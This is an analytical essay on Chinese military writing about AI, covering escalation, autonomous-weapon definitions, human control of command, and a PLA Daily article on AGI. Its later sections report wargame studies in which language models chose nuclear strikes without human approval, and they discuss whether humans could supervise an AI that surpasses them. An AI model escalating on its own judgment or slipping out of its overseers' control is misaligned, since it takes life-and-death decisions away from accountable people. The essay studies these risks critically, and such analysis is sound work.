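Bresnick's article on escalation, published in September 2024, reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles. CSET says that he drew on his earlier study for it, so it is not independent evidence, but it describes in more detail how the Chinese writers thought a war might start or spread. Bresnick reports that in nearly every article that discussed AI and escalation, the writers expected AI to make escalation harder to control.

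Some of the paths begin with false information. An invented case puts the steps together:

1. A program that searches satellite images for missile launchers has learned mainly from exercises. It mistakes a convoy of lorries for launchers on their way to firing positions.
2. The officers on duty cannot see why the program raised the alarm. They are used to relying on it, so they believe it.
3. They fear that the enemy will destroy their own missiles if they wait, and advise their leaders to fire first.
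4. The other government had planned no attack. Now it sees a real one and retaliates.

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warned in 2021 that biased algorithms could produce misjudgments and false alarms that threaten stability between great powers. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun warned in 2022 that people might rely on AI too much and escalate by accident. Most writers in the earlier study also thought new technologies would make pre-emptive strikes more likely.

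War can also escalate when all the information is correct. AI speeds up operations, so leaders have less time to decide and hand more decisions to machines. The two sides' machines then respond to each other before anyone can consider whether the fight is worth having. Some authors thought this could push the combatants towards "infinite escalation". Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019), of the National University of Defense Technology, had already introduced Chinese readers to a version of this argument. They helped translate *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre, and reviewed it in a Peking University journal. Scharre compares such a "flash war" to a stock market crash in which trading programs react to each other within fractions of a second. An exchange can suspend trading, but no common authority could suspend a battle between two hostile navies.

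Zhu and Long also relayed Scharre's point that autonomous weapons could make a war hard to end. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had agreed on peace, because the news had not reached them. An autonomous submarine that is out of contact could likewise fight on after a ceasefire. This is a practical concern for the PLA, given the Chinese engineers' complaints about underwater communications.

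Escalation could reach nuclear weapons in several ways. Some authors feared that cyber weapons or autonomous weapons would attack nuclear forces or the systems that command them. Cyberattacks move fast, and a government may not know whether an intruder is already in its networks. If it finds one in its nuclear systems, it has to guess whether the intruder came to spy or to disable its missiles, and if it assumes the worst, it may launch while it still can. Other authors worried that AI inside the nuclear command system could behave unexpectedly, making the system less reliable and causing a nuclear war by accident. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden addressed this danger in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The arms race makes all these dangers worse, because a government that fears falling behind may deploy a system before testing it properly.

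Experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale use of AI would increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises, and scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force agreed. Bresnick cites no trial or wargame behind these warnings, so they should be read as arguments about what could happen. If the warnings are right, they undermine the PLA's older theory that it can escalate in measured steps and profit from a crisis. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its official guidance because of them.

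### Would nuclear deterrence still hold?

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars, disagreed with the majority and held in 2020 that AI does not upset nuclear stability. But Bresnick cites their article among those that expected emerging technologies to make combat faster and less predictable. He also cites it for the view that AI was still too narrow to change war much in the short term.

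The logic of deterrence gives them some support. Nuclear deterrence depends more on weapons surviving an attack than on speed. Suppose a country has 100 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and an enemy uses AI to find and destroy 95 of them. The remaining five could still destroy five cities, so the enemy has good reason not to attack. A first strike would look safe only if AI found almost every warhead and the attacker was sure that it had. The argument is weaker for a country with a small arsenal, because an enemy would have fewer warheads to find and destroy.

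But this mainly addresses the fear of a deliberate first strike. It doesn't help with the false alarm about the lorries, where officers fire because they think an attack has begun, or with an intruder in the command network who makes a government doubt that its surviving missiles would launch.

Zhu and Long also relayed Scharre's argument that autonomous weapons could promote stability. Leaders who believe these weapons are unpredictable may be more careful in a crisis, as people are when they face a madman. Autonomous weapons also depend less on satellites, so an enemy gains less by attacking satellites first. Zhu and Long concluded that it was too early to tell whether such weapons would make war more or less likely. They were therefore less pessimistic than most of the writers Bresnick later reviewed.

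### Five criteria in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. China's diplomats presented their five-part definition there in 2018 and, with small changes, in 2022.

A drone that hunts radars illustrates how the criteria work. It flies to an assigned area, searches for radar signals, chooses a target and dives on it with a warhead. Nobody approves the attack, but an operator can call the drone back at any time before the dive.

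| Criterion | What it means | The recallable drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill | Meets it |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task | Arguable: nobody has to act after launch, but the operator can |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it | Does not meet it |
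| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, place or target | Does not meet it: it attacks only radars in one area |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expected | Does not meet it: its software stays the same in flight |

If a weapon has to meet all five criteria, the recall order alone puts the drone outside the definition. The drone would fall outside even without the recall order, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. Zhu and Long note that Scharre uses the Harpy, an Israeli drone of roughly this kind, as his example of a fully autonomous weapon. China's definition therefore excludes a weapon that Scharre, a leading American expert, treats as typical of the class.

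The wording is not quite clear about whether a weapon needs all five characteristics. The diplomats wrote, in effect, that the characteristics include but are not limited to these five. If a weapon needs all of them, additional characteristics would narrow the definition further. If the list only gives warning signs, one or two might be enough, and the drone could meet the definition after all. Most foreign readers assume that a weapon needs all five.

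The termination criterion is also unclear about whether "impossible to stop" refers to the drone's design or to what the operator can do at that moment. If the enemy jams the radio link after launch, the operator can no longer send a recall order, even though the designers included one. The Chinese engineers who complained about jamming would expect this to happen often, and mainly in the kind of war where recalling a drone matters most.

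Critics say the definition permits nearly all autonomous weapons. Kania observed that armies have no use for a weapon they cannot switch off. The laws of war also already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The ban China proposed in 2018 covered only the use of such weapons, so laboratories could keep developing them.

China defends its position by arguing that the talks have to separate autonomous weapons from the automated ones that many militaries already use. The American Aegis system, for example, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself while the crew supervises. A broad ban could outlaw it, and no major naval power would sign such a ban. Chinese diplomats also objected in 2018 that phrases such as "meaningful human control" were too general to serve as a legal rule. The 2022 paper does, however, require even "acceptable" weapons to stay under human control.

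The defence explains why China wants a narrow definition, but not why it must be this narrow. A treaty could exempt ships' missile defences by name instead of banning only weapons that, among other things, learn by themselves and kill indiscriminately. China's proposed rules for acceptable weapons are better than its definition of banned ones. They would apply to the radar-hunting drone and raise the question of what its operator should do when he loses the link to it.

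### Joining the talks and preparing for failure

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on the military use of AI to a review conference of the same convention. China called on governments, especially those of major powers, to be prudent and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It said they should make sure that humans can suspend a weapon at any time and bear the final responsibility for its use. It also called on them to train operators, sort military uses of AI by risk, and avoid immature technology that could have serious consequences.

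The last request closely resembles what the engineers were writing in Chinese journals, which suggests that the diplomats had not invented the concern for a foreign audience. The request also suited China's interests, since most of those engineers thought the United States was ahead, and a side that is behind gains time if everyone slows down. The paper contained no test for deciding when a technology is mature and no way for one country to check another's weapons, so a government could endorse all of it without changing anything it was building.

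The Chinese defence scholars Zhu and Long relayed Scharre's explanation that the talks had stalled because governments disagreed about definitions, nobody knew how the weapons would perform, and each country wanted to protect its own interests. Scharre also pointed out that non-governmental organizations were pushing hardest for a ban, whereas major military powers had led most successful bans in the past. Zhu and Long criticized his book for American bias, including in its remarks on China, and thought its arms control proposals lacked depth. They did not dispute his view that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions, and added that handing such decisions entirely to machines would free war from the restraint of law.

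In 2022 Long Kun and Xu Nengwu advised China to take part in arms control for military AI while preparing for the possibility that it would fail. This is sensible advice for any one country, but it means that a Chinese diplomat can argue sincerely for human control in Geneva while the PLA develops autonomous weapons in case the talks collapse. Other governments can see the weapons more easily than the reasons for them, and may prepare for failure too. In the book that Long helped to translate, Scharre similarly describes the main danger of an arms race in autonomous weapons as each country building them for fear that another will have them first.

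## 2023 and 2024: language models and the commander's final decision

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Xi Jinping again called for intelligentization at a party congress. AlphaGo had shown PLA theorists that a machine could win at one board game, but ChatGPT could answer questions, summarize reports and draft text on almost any subject, which is much of what a military staff does. Contributors to PLA Daily began to discuss how much of a headquarters' work such a program could do, and what the commander would still have to decide.

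### The theory pages in 2023

Takagi surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI. Forty described uses for AI in decision-making, 27 in unmanned weapons, 14 in cognitive operations (attempts to change what people on the other side think and feel) and 10 in situational awareness (a commander's knowledge of the battlefield and the forces on it). Some also covered training, logistics or weapons development.

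Command therefore got more attention than armed robots. But the count doesn't measure how much of a decision each writer would hand over to AI, so a writer who wanted AI to sort reports counts the same as one who wanted it to run the battle.

Authors discussed language models in most of these areas. They wanted the models to extract useful facts from open sources in real time, write training scenarios and generate code for the robots that make weapons. In cognitive operations, a model could analyse public opinion in the target country and write disinformation tailored to it.

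Other contributors explained why a chatbot would be poorly suited to a staff officer's work. ChatGPT predicts the next word from patterns in its training text. It does not understand its own errors, and its developers cannot update it in real time. The contributors wrote that it can give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training text. If an officer asks whether a damaged bridge will still carry tanks, a model without the engineers' survey may answer as fluently as one that has it.

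The contributors disagreed about how capable AI would become. Some thought it could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a technological singularity, so humans would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Others saw a good chance that AI would surpass most commanders, because it had already scored higher than 90% of candidates in the American bar exam and 99% in a biology olympiad. They also cited AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and beat its predecessor, AlphaGo. They thought AI might likewise learn to predict future wars without studying past ones.

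Both comparisons are weak. An exam has an answer key, and AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, practised under fixed rules. A simulated war is built on its programmers' assumptions about the enemy, so a program that fights it a million times mostly gets better at beating the enemy they assumed.

### The dangers they listed

PLA Daily's contributors also named many dangers. The table sorts the ones that Takagi reports by what escapes control.

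| What escapes control | Dangers in the 2023 articles |
|---|---|
| A weapon | It acts against its operator's intentions, malfunctions because of biased training data, or kills civilians indiscriminately in a confusing battle |
| A crisis | Unmanned weapons strike first although nobody intended it; operations outpace political leaders and the war escalates |
| Human command | None listed |
| An AI more capable than its overseers | None listed |

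Two other worries don't fit any row: that violent conflicts will become more frequent, and that the use of AI will violate the ethics and laws of war. Some authors wanted a human in the loop because, they wrote, AI has no morality or empathy and does not understand the rules of war.

The two empty rows are more surprising. Forty articles recommended AI for decision-making, yet Takagi lists no warning that a commander might trust it too much. He does not count the articles that raised each danger, so he may have left out a rare one. In 2026, a contributor did warn about AI that flatters its users, according to SCMP's *China's military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy*.

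Some authors in the newspaper did write about superhuman AI. They expected future AI to find weaknesses that humans had missed, use tactics that defy common sense and upgrade itself rapidly, until existing theories of war could no longer explain events. Someone who feared losing control of an AI would describe it in much the same way, but these authors offered the description as a reason not to underrate the technology.

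### Advising, drafting, directing

Some contributors expected AI to enter command in three phases. In a hypothetical case that illustrates what each phase would leave to the human, a brigade commander has two days to plan the capture of a small port.

When AI only advises, it improves human decisions. Developers train a language model on accounts of past wars, including ancient ones, and the commander asks it about similar cases while he analyses his mission. For the port, the model might describe three earlier landings and explain why one failed. The commander keeps almost all of the decision, since his staff still write the plan and he can look up the landings in a history book if the answer seems odd.

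When AI drafts the plans, the commander gives it guidance, such as to take the port by dawn and leave the fuel tanks intact. The model then generates the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan and even the entire operational plan. The commander still sets the aim and the limits, and he can reject the result. But the plan contains hundreds of smaller choices, and he has time to examine only a few. He also doesn't see the alternatives the model discarded. If it ruled out a landing further north because of an outdated chart, the finished plan may not show this.

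When AI directs the operation, its role extends from planning to combat, and it dominates decisions on the battlefield. If a landing craft sinks, for example, the system sends the next wave to another beach and redirects the artillery before the commander has read the report. He controls the operation only through his original order and perhaps a switch that stops the system. Stopping it halfway through a landing could strand his troops, so he might hesitate even if he suspected a fault.

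Interest in AI advice and AI-drafted plans extends beyond China. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* describes commanders around the world who hope AI will help them combine a lot of information quickly. American researchers also see a similar progression. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that autonomy can erode the human decision loop as AI moves from analysis to directing operations.

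Some PLA Daily authors thought AI was likely to reach the point of directing combat. One technical objection was that a battlefield network has so many interacting parts that only quantum computers could relearn it within minutes or seconds. This is a reason to expect a delay, since a faster computer would remove the problem. Yuan Yun and his co-authors had proposed a firmer limit in 2019, reserving strategic decisions for humans no matter how good AI became. The three phases, as Takagi describes them, contain no such limit.

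### Why build it anyway?

The PLA's writers knew about the dangers of AI and still wanted it at the centre of military reform. Takagi argues that this is because they expect AI to create new forms of war, in which today's problems may no longer matter. Their thinking reflects a saying that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. If the PLA designs the next form of war, it can fight the United States by rules it has set itself.

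One argument in the articles compares loss of control to the horse manure in London's streets in the early twentieth century. The city had 300,000 horses, and nobody could solve the problem until the car replaced the carriage. The comparison fails because manure was a problem with the old technology, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong people is a problem with the new one. The car also brought crashes, which drivers still have to deal with.

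The authors based a better argument on ChatGPT itself. It was trained on far more data than earlier systems and responds almost like a person, so they inferred that enough data and complexity can produce abilities that smaller systems lack. It was sensible not to judge future AI by the faults of 2023. But a more capable system isn't necessarily more obedient, and an army that expects its AI to surprise the enemy has to consider whether it will also act in ways its own officers don't expect.

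Takagi is undecided about whether the PLA's bet will succeed. He recalls the strategists of the 1920s who wrongly thought that bombers alone could win wars. He also recalls Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The French had more and better tanks than the Germans but used them to support infantry, while the Germans had developed a new way of fighting with theirs.

His explanation is probably right about the writers who described new forms of war, but it's less convincing for the PLA as a whole. He combined the views of many contributors, and those who listed dangers may not be those who dismissed them. A simpler reason to persist is also that Xi had already made intelligentization a goal. A serving officer writing in the CMC's newspaper could discuss how to achieve it but could hardly question whether to pursue it, so the dangers he listed were mainly problems for engineers to solve. RAND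 (2026) connects that goal to a larger one, matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

### "Humans plan and AI executes"

On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily published an article on why AI should not replace the commander. The South China Morning Post covered it on 2 January 2025, in a report that The Star reprinted as *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that PLA Daily repeats this message whenever it discusses AI and command. The article's reasons are more useful than its message because they show what might change the writer's mind.

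The writer's first reason was that AI cannot take responsibility for its decisions, or reflect on its actions as a human commander does when he revises a plan. The second was that AI lacks originality because it works within the limits of its algorithms, while a human can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weakness. The last was that AI is an opaque "black box", so a human should make the final decision to guard against its errors.

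The argument from originality depends on the state of the technology. Contributors to the same newspaper had predicted in 2023 that AI would invent tactics no human would think of. If they are right, this reason for keeping the commander disappears. (Three weeks later PLA Daily published Rong and Hu's article on AI that surpasses its overseers.)

A commander who cannot see how an AI system reached a recommendation has good reason to check it, but little basis for knowing when to refuse it.

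Accountability would still be a reason to leave the final decision to the commander even if AI became far better than any general. But a rule about who is responsible determines whom to punish afterwards, without giving that person any more influence over what happens.

The writer also described two divisions of labour. In one, machines analyse data and suggest actions, and a human decides. In the other, "humans plan and AI executes". Execution includes shooting, so the second division could give AI the decisions that make people worry about autonomous weapons, even though the writer wanted to keep some human oversight. The second division also conflicts with the 2023 forecasts, in which AI takes over drafting plans.

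### What a final say requires

An officer's final say gives him control over a machine only if he has time to consider its proposal, has information from another source, and can refuse the proposal in practice.

Two Chinese civilian scholars, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), make a similar argument about the United States in an article on how American military AI affects strategic stability between the two countries. They note that the United States promises to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but argue that the human's final decision will inevitably depend on the AI's judgment. They cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That leaves an officer time to read the recommendation and press a button, but not to call another headquarters and ask what its radar shows, as he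 could in 20 minutes.

Large numbers of recommendations have the same effect as short deadlines. Suppose software recommends 200 strikes in one night, and four of them are mistakes. The officer has time to check only ten, which he picks at random, and he approves the rest without checking them. Although he makes the final decision on every strike, there is about an 81% chance that the ten he checks include none of the four mistakes.

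Writers in PLA Daily wanted AI to build the picture of the battlefield as well as recommend what to do, which would leave officers with little independent information for checking its recommendations. If a false radar echo gets into that picture, an officer who compares the recommendation with the picture will find that they agree. An enemy would have good reason to plant such echoes. Du Kai and colleagues (2024), most of them at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, recommend looking for ways to fight an opponent's AI-assisted command, and an opponent can look for ways to fight the PLA's.

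People also lose the habit of rejecting a system's output. Ding and Jiang write that users tend to accept it uncritically, neglect regular checks, and assume that the old system's safeguards still exist in the new one. They add that humans resent betrayal by other people more than betrayal by machines. Their combat example is Lavender, which Israel used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators reported that they contributed almost nothing apart from approval. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls the habit of leaving mental work to a machine "cognitive offloading".

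*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine has used loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before striking) that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. The PLA Daily writer had claimed that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to human operators. At best, this describes how armies prefer to use them, since some, such as Aegis, can fire by themselves.

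The commander's authority still has value. A decision to invade an island takes weeks, and leaders can consult people who have never seen the software's output. Faster staff work could even strengthen human control, because if AI drafts the plan for the port in an hour, the commander has 47 hours left to check it for mistakes.

Whether the commander may use the 47 hours for that depends on why the PLA wants speed. Many writers in Takagi's survey wanted quick decisions so that the PLA could seize the initiative by acting first. An army with that aim will use the 47 hours to attack. The promise that a human will make the final decision is therefore most credible for slow decisions at the top of the command, and least credible for the fast ones that these writers most wanted AI to help with.

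Ding and Jiang don't apply their argument to the PLA. They urge China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces, and say that better warning and command systems would give its leaders more time and reduce misjudgment. They may be right, since detecting a missile earlier leaves more time to think. But the United States could benefit in the same way, and Chinese officers are presumably as likely as American ones to trust a machine too much.

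### Lima, November 2024

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use ..." when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

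Together, the Chinese texts confirm both points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but not the one on military AI. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson included both in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, stated the contrast more directly, reporting that humans "instead of AI" were to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

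Neither government defined human control, offered a way to verify it or set a date for further talks on it. The agreement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers the decision to use them but not the systems that inform that decision. A president who orders retaliation because of a false alarm from warning software has still made the decision himself. Ding and Jiang describe this gap. The only part of the agreement that applies to conventional weapons, the subject of most PLA writing on AI, is the promise to be prudent.

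American officials made only modest claims for the Biden-Xi agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle to build on. He was concerned about the long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on nothing in this area, though he did not believe anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, and VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

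Still, the statement is better evidence of Chinese policy than an article in PLA Daily, since Xi made the commitment himself and his government published it. But it was an easy commitment to make, because he was never likely to give up that decision.

### The Hague and Seoul

China's record at the international summits on responsible military AI is less consistent. The first was held in The Hague in February 2023, and press reports at the time counted China among the governments that endorsed its non-binding call to action. The second was held in Seoul in September 2024. A reporter told Sullivan in Lima that China had refused to sign the Seoul document, which the reporter summarized as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. These journalists' accounts are weaker evidence than the Lima texts, which both governments published.

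Sullivan neither confirmed nor disputed the reporter's account. When asked whether Beijing had changed its position, he said only that the two sides did not have the agreement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023 but had it now, and that China would have to explain its own decisions.

If the account is right, China rejected in September something close to what it accepted in November. One possible reason is that the Seoul summit took place outside the UN. *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China's submission on military AI under a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, calls for the UN to play its due role and for all countries to be able to take part. But the summit in The Hague also took place outside the UN, so this can't be the whole explanation. Chinese leaders may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the American president, as one great power to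 another. Or they may have objected to other parts of the Seoul document.

The UN submission is the fuller statement of what China says it wants. In it, China repeats the 2021 position paper's request that major powers not seek absolute military advantage, and calls for a system of risk assessment and testing and for national laws on the subject. The submission does not mention nuclear weapons. It again gives humans the final responsibility and says that states must ensure humans control "relevant" weapon systems, without specifying which ones or how. It lists responsibility and control as one principle, but the officer who approved 200 strikes was fully responsible for them and had very little control over them.

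## January 2025: a PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily published a full-page article, "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. It is the clearest known PLA text on the fear that humans might be unable to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The article appeared in the newspaper's military forum, in a column on intelligentized warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Xinhua and other outlets reposted it.

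Both authors work at the Joint Operations College of the National Defense University. Hu is a professor who held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order awarding Hu a military merit citation. By 2020, users of the PLA's education platform had played Hu's audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times. Because the PLA relies heavily on wargames, his work is important to its thinking about future war.

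### Which "general" AI?

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either a machine that matches humans at most mental work or AI that is useful for many purposes. A city that promises to support it may therefore be planning to build a system that can do a scientist's work or to subsidize a chatbot for its tax office.

Rong and Hu write the Chinese term once and then switch to the English letters "AGI". An editor's note above the article describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, so Rong and Hu apparently use the term in its more ambitious sense. But they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI" and often write as if AGI already existed. Many of their warnings therefore apply to the chatbots of 2025, and only their passage on supervision is clearly about a machine that surpasses people.

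### More than a better tool

Rong and Hu argue that AGI could revolutionize war. They expect it to react faster and know more than any human and, above all, to speed up scientific and technological progress. Many people, they write, see large models as an "enabling" technology that improves existing weapons but cannot revolutionize war. Cyber weapons are a precedent for this view, since many countries once had hopes for them that now look exaggerated.

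Rong and Hu's best argument is that artificial general intelligence could speed up military research. A machine that could do the work of a weapons laboratory would improve guns, radars and its own successors, while software that aims a gun improves only that gun. An army that had such a machine a year before its enemy might get ahead in many fields at once. This argument assumes the machine can be built, and Rong and Hu give no evidence about when that might happen. They also argue that "enabling" is too weak a word for what AI already does in intelligence analysis, training and logistics. That is less convincing, because in those jobs AI mostly helps people do existing work faster.

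### Striking first with unfinished weapons

Some scholars hope that AGI will prevent wars by judging each side's strength and will correctly. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge these. Rong and Hu agree that AGI could reduce miscalculation, but they argue that not every war starts with a mistake and that an opaque machine creates a new uncertainty, an "artificial intelligence fog". Precise predictions could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them to gamble.

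Rong and Hu then argue that AGI favours the attacker, which makes striking first the best defence and raises the risk of war. Whether this is right depends on how much a first strike destroys. Suppose two navies have 100 missile launchers each. If a surprise attack destroys 90, the victim has only ten left to answer with, so both navies have a reason to go first. If it destroys 30, the victim can answer with 70, and attacking is much less attractive. Rong and Hu assume something like the first case because AGI would make weapons fast and let them attack in swarms. But AGI could also help a defender hide launchers and shoot down drones, and they don't explain why the attacker would gain more. They do treat the temptation to strike first as a danger, whereas some of the earlier PLA writers in CNA's survey had praised striking first without asking how it might escalate.

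Rong and Hu also think states will very likely send immature AGI weapons into battle, because some countries are technologically behind others. Presumably they mean that a country that is behind won't wait to finish testing. They don't say whether this applies to China. Recent wars have already led small and medium-sized countries to buy large numbers of drones, and Rong and Hu expect cheap AGI-based weapons to start another arms race.

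The article's warning about immature weapons is its most solid, since it applies to any autonomous weapon, with or without AGI. The claim that AGI would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons is only partly right. Few organizations can afford the computing power to train the most capable models, but a finished model is easy to copy, so its spread depends largely on whether someone publishes or steals it.

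### Who may fire?

Rong and Hu next ask whether AGI could be the ultimate deterrent, as nuclear weapons are when each side can destroy the other. They think AGI would deter much less if humans kept the authority to fire, presumably because an enemy could hope that the humans would hesitate. But giving AGI that authority would let a machine with no stake in human life decide who dies. They do not choose between the two options.

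The first half of the dilemma is doubtful. Nuclear deterrence has long rested on threats that human leaders would have to carry out. The enemy only has to believe that they probably would, and that enough weapons would survive. Automatic firing strengthens deterrence mainly when an attack would leave nobody time to respond. Rong and Hu also consider only full oversight with a human in the loop and complete autonomy with the human out of it. They omit supervision by a human on the loop, which PLA theorists had favoured in 2017.

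Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, compare the article with work by more optimistic PLA-affiliated researchers, who expect AI to strengthen deterrence by helping governments perceive threats and send signals. These researchers also acknowledge that governments would struggle to judge each other's capabilities. The quality of software, for example, isn't visible to satellites in the way that missile silos are. They therefore want arms control to cover AI. Morris and Gao conclude that the PLA is still debating how AI affects deterrence.

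### The wargame behind the warning

To show the danger of giving AGI the authority to fire, Rong and Hu cite wargame research from "Cornell University". They write that large models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, who worked at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern University, reported this experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Cornell only hosts the website where they posted the paper, but journalists often credited the university with the research. Rong and Hu probably took the finding from press coverage.

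In each simulation, eight copies of one language model governed eight fictional countries for 14 days. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Every day, each copy wrote down its reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Another model then summarized the consequences for all eight copies. The actions took effect without human approval, and the researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences. There were three scenarios. One began after an invasion, another began after a cyberattack, and the neutral scenario began after neither. The researchers tested five models and ran each one ten times in each scenario.

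The table gives the average share of nuclear actions among all the actions a model took.

| Model | Neutral | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

GPT-4-Base is the raw version of GPT-4, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to make it more helpful and less harmful. That training seems to have made a large difference. But even at 0.21%, GPT-3.5 took about one nuclear action per simulation. In one case, playing a country called Red, it launched a full nuclear attack on Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. It justified the attack with the first-strike logic that Rong and Hu fear. All five models also built up their military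 forces in every scenario, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation.

Rong and Hu's phrase "neutral posture" makes the result sound stranger than it was, because only the starting situation was neutral and the countries still had conflicting goals. It remains worrying that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons about as often when no country had attacked another beforehand as when one had.

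Rivera and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. They simplified the world, let actions take effect immediately and did little testing of how prompt wording affected the results. They suspected that the models had absorbed a bias from international relations scholarship, which they thought dealt more with escalation than de-escalation, but they didn't test this. The five models are also several generations old, so the figures don't show how often a model current in 2026 would recommend a nuclear strike.

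### Fifty words of instructions

A later experiment suggests that users can restrain such models fairly easily. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored escalation as the original study did, with −2 for a conciliatory action and 60 for a nuclear one.

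They first lowered the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is. At the lowest setting, the average score fell by 48%. In a separate test, they told the model to write about ways to de-escalate before it chose its actions. The score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten simulations to none. Adding a short summary of expert advice on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

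Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation isn't a fixed property of these models. But if fewer than 50 words can make a model escalate less, a different 50 might make it escalate more, and an army that wants to seize the initiative might prefer that version. Their score also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

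They tested only one model, but they also summarize a broader study by Jensen and colleagues, which tested seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. How much an AI escalates therefore depends on the choice of model, its instructions and the country it represents.

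These experiments are about bad judgment. In the game, the models launched nuclear weapons because researchers had let them, and the researchers could have ended the game at any time. Rong and Hu next discuss a different problem, an AI that its operators can't stop.

### Supervising something cleverer

In 2023, some PLA Daily contributors had described superhuman AI as a source of surprising tactics. Rong and Hu instead ask whether humans could still supervise and control an AGI that surpassed them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They add that some research teams think humans may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. They write that the question deserves deep reflection, but discuss it for only a few sentences.

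Hinton's remark is a good reason to worry, but it isn't proof. Generals command engineers who may be cleverer than they are, and the engineers usually obey. The gap in intelligence is small, a general can have a second engineer check the first one's work, and the engineers have careers to lose and mostly share his goals. An AI far more capable than its overseers might have no such reasons to obey, so they would need other ways to keep control of it.

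Rong and Hu name one substitute, shared values. Later they write that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values, but this doesn't answer their own earlier question of whether humans can control such a machine. Their reasons also concern smaller problems. They fear that people could misuse AI in moments of passion, which is a reason to restrain people rather than to give them control of AI. They also argue that AI needs oversight because humans train it and it will always have some bias. That is a sensible reason to oversee a targeting program, but a superhuman AI would be no easier to control if it had no bias.

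Rong and Hu don't say whose values they mean, which is an awkward question for the PLA because it is the Communist Party's army. In a 2026 RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found no PLA journal articles or reports specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems are politically reliable by default. If so, the PLA is taking for granted a version of what Rong and Hu call for.

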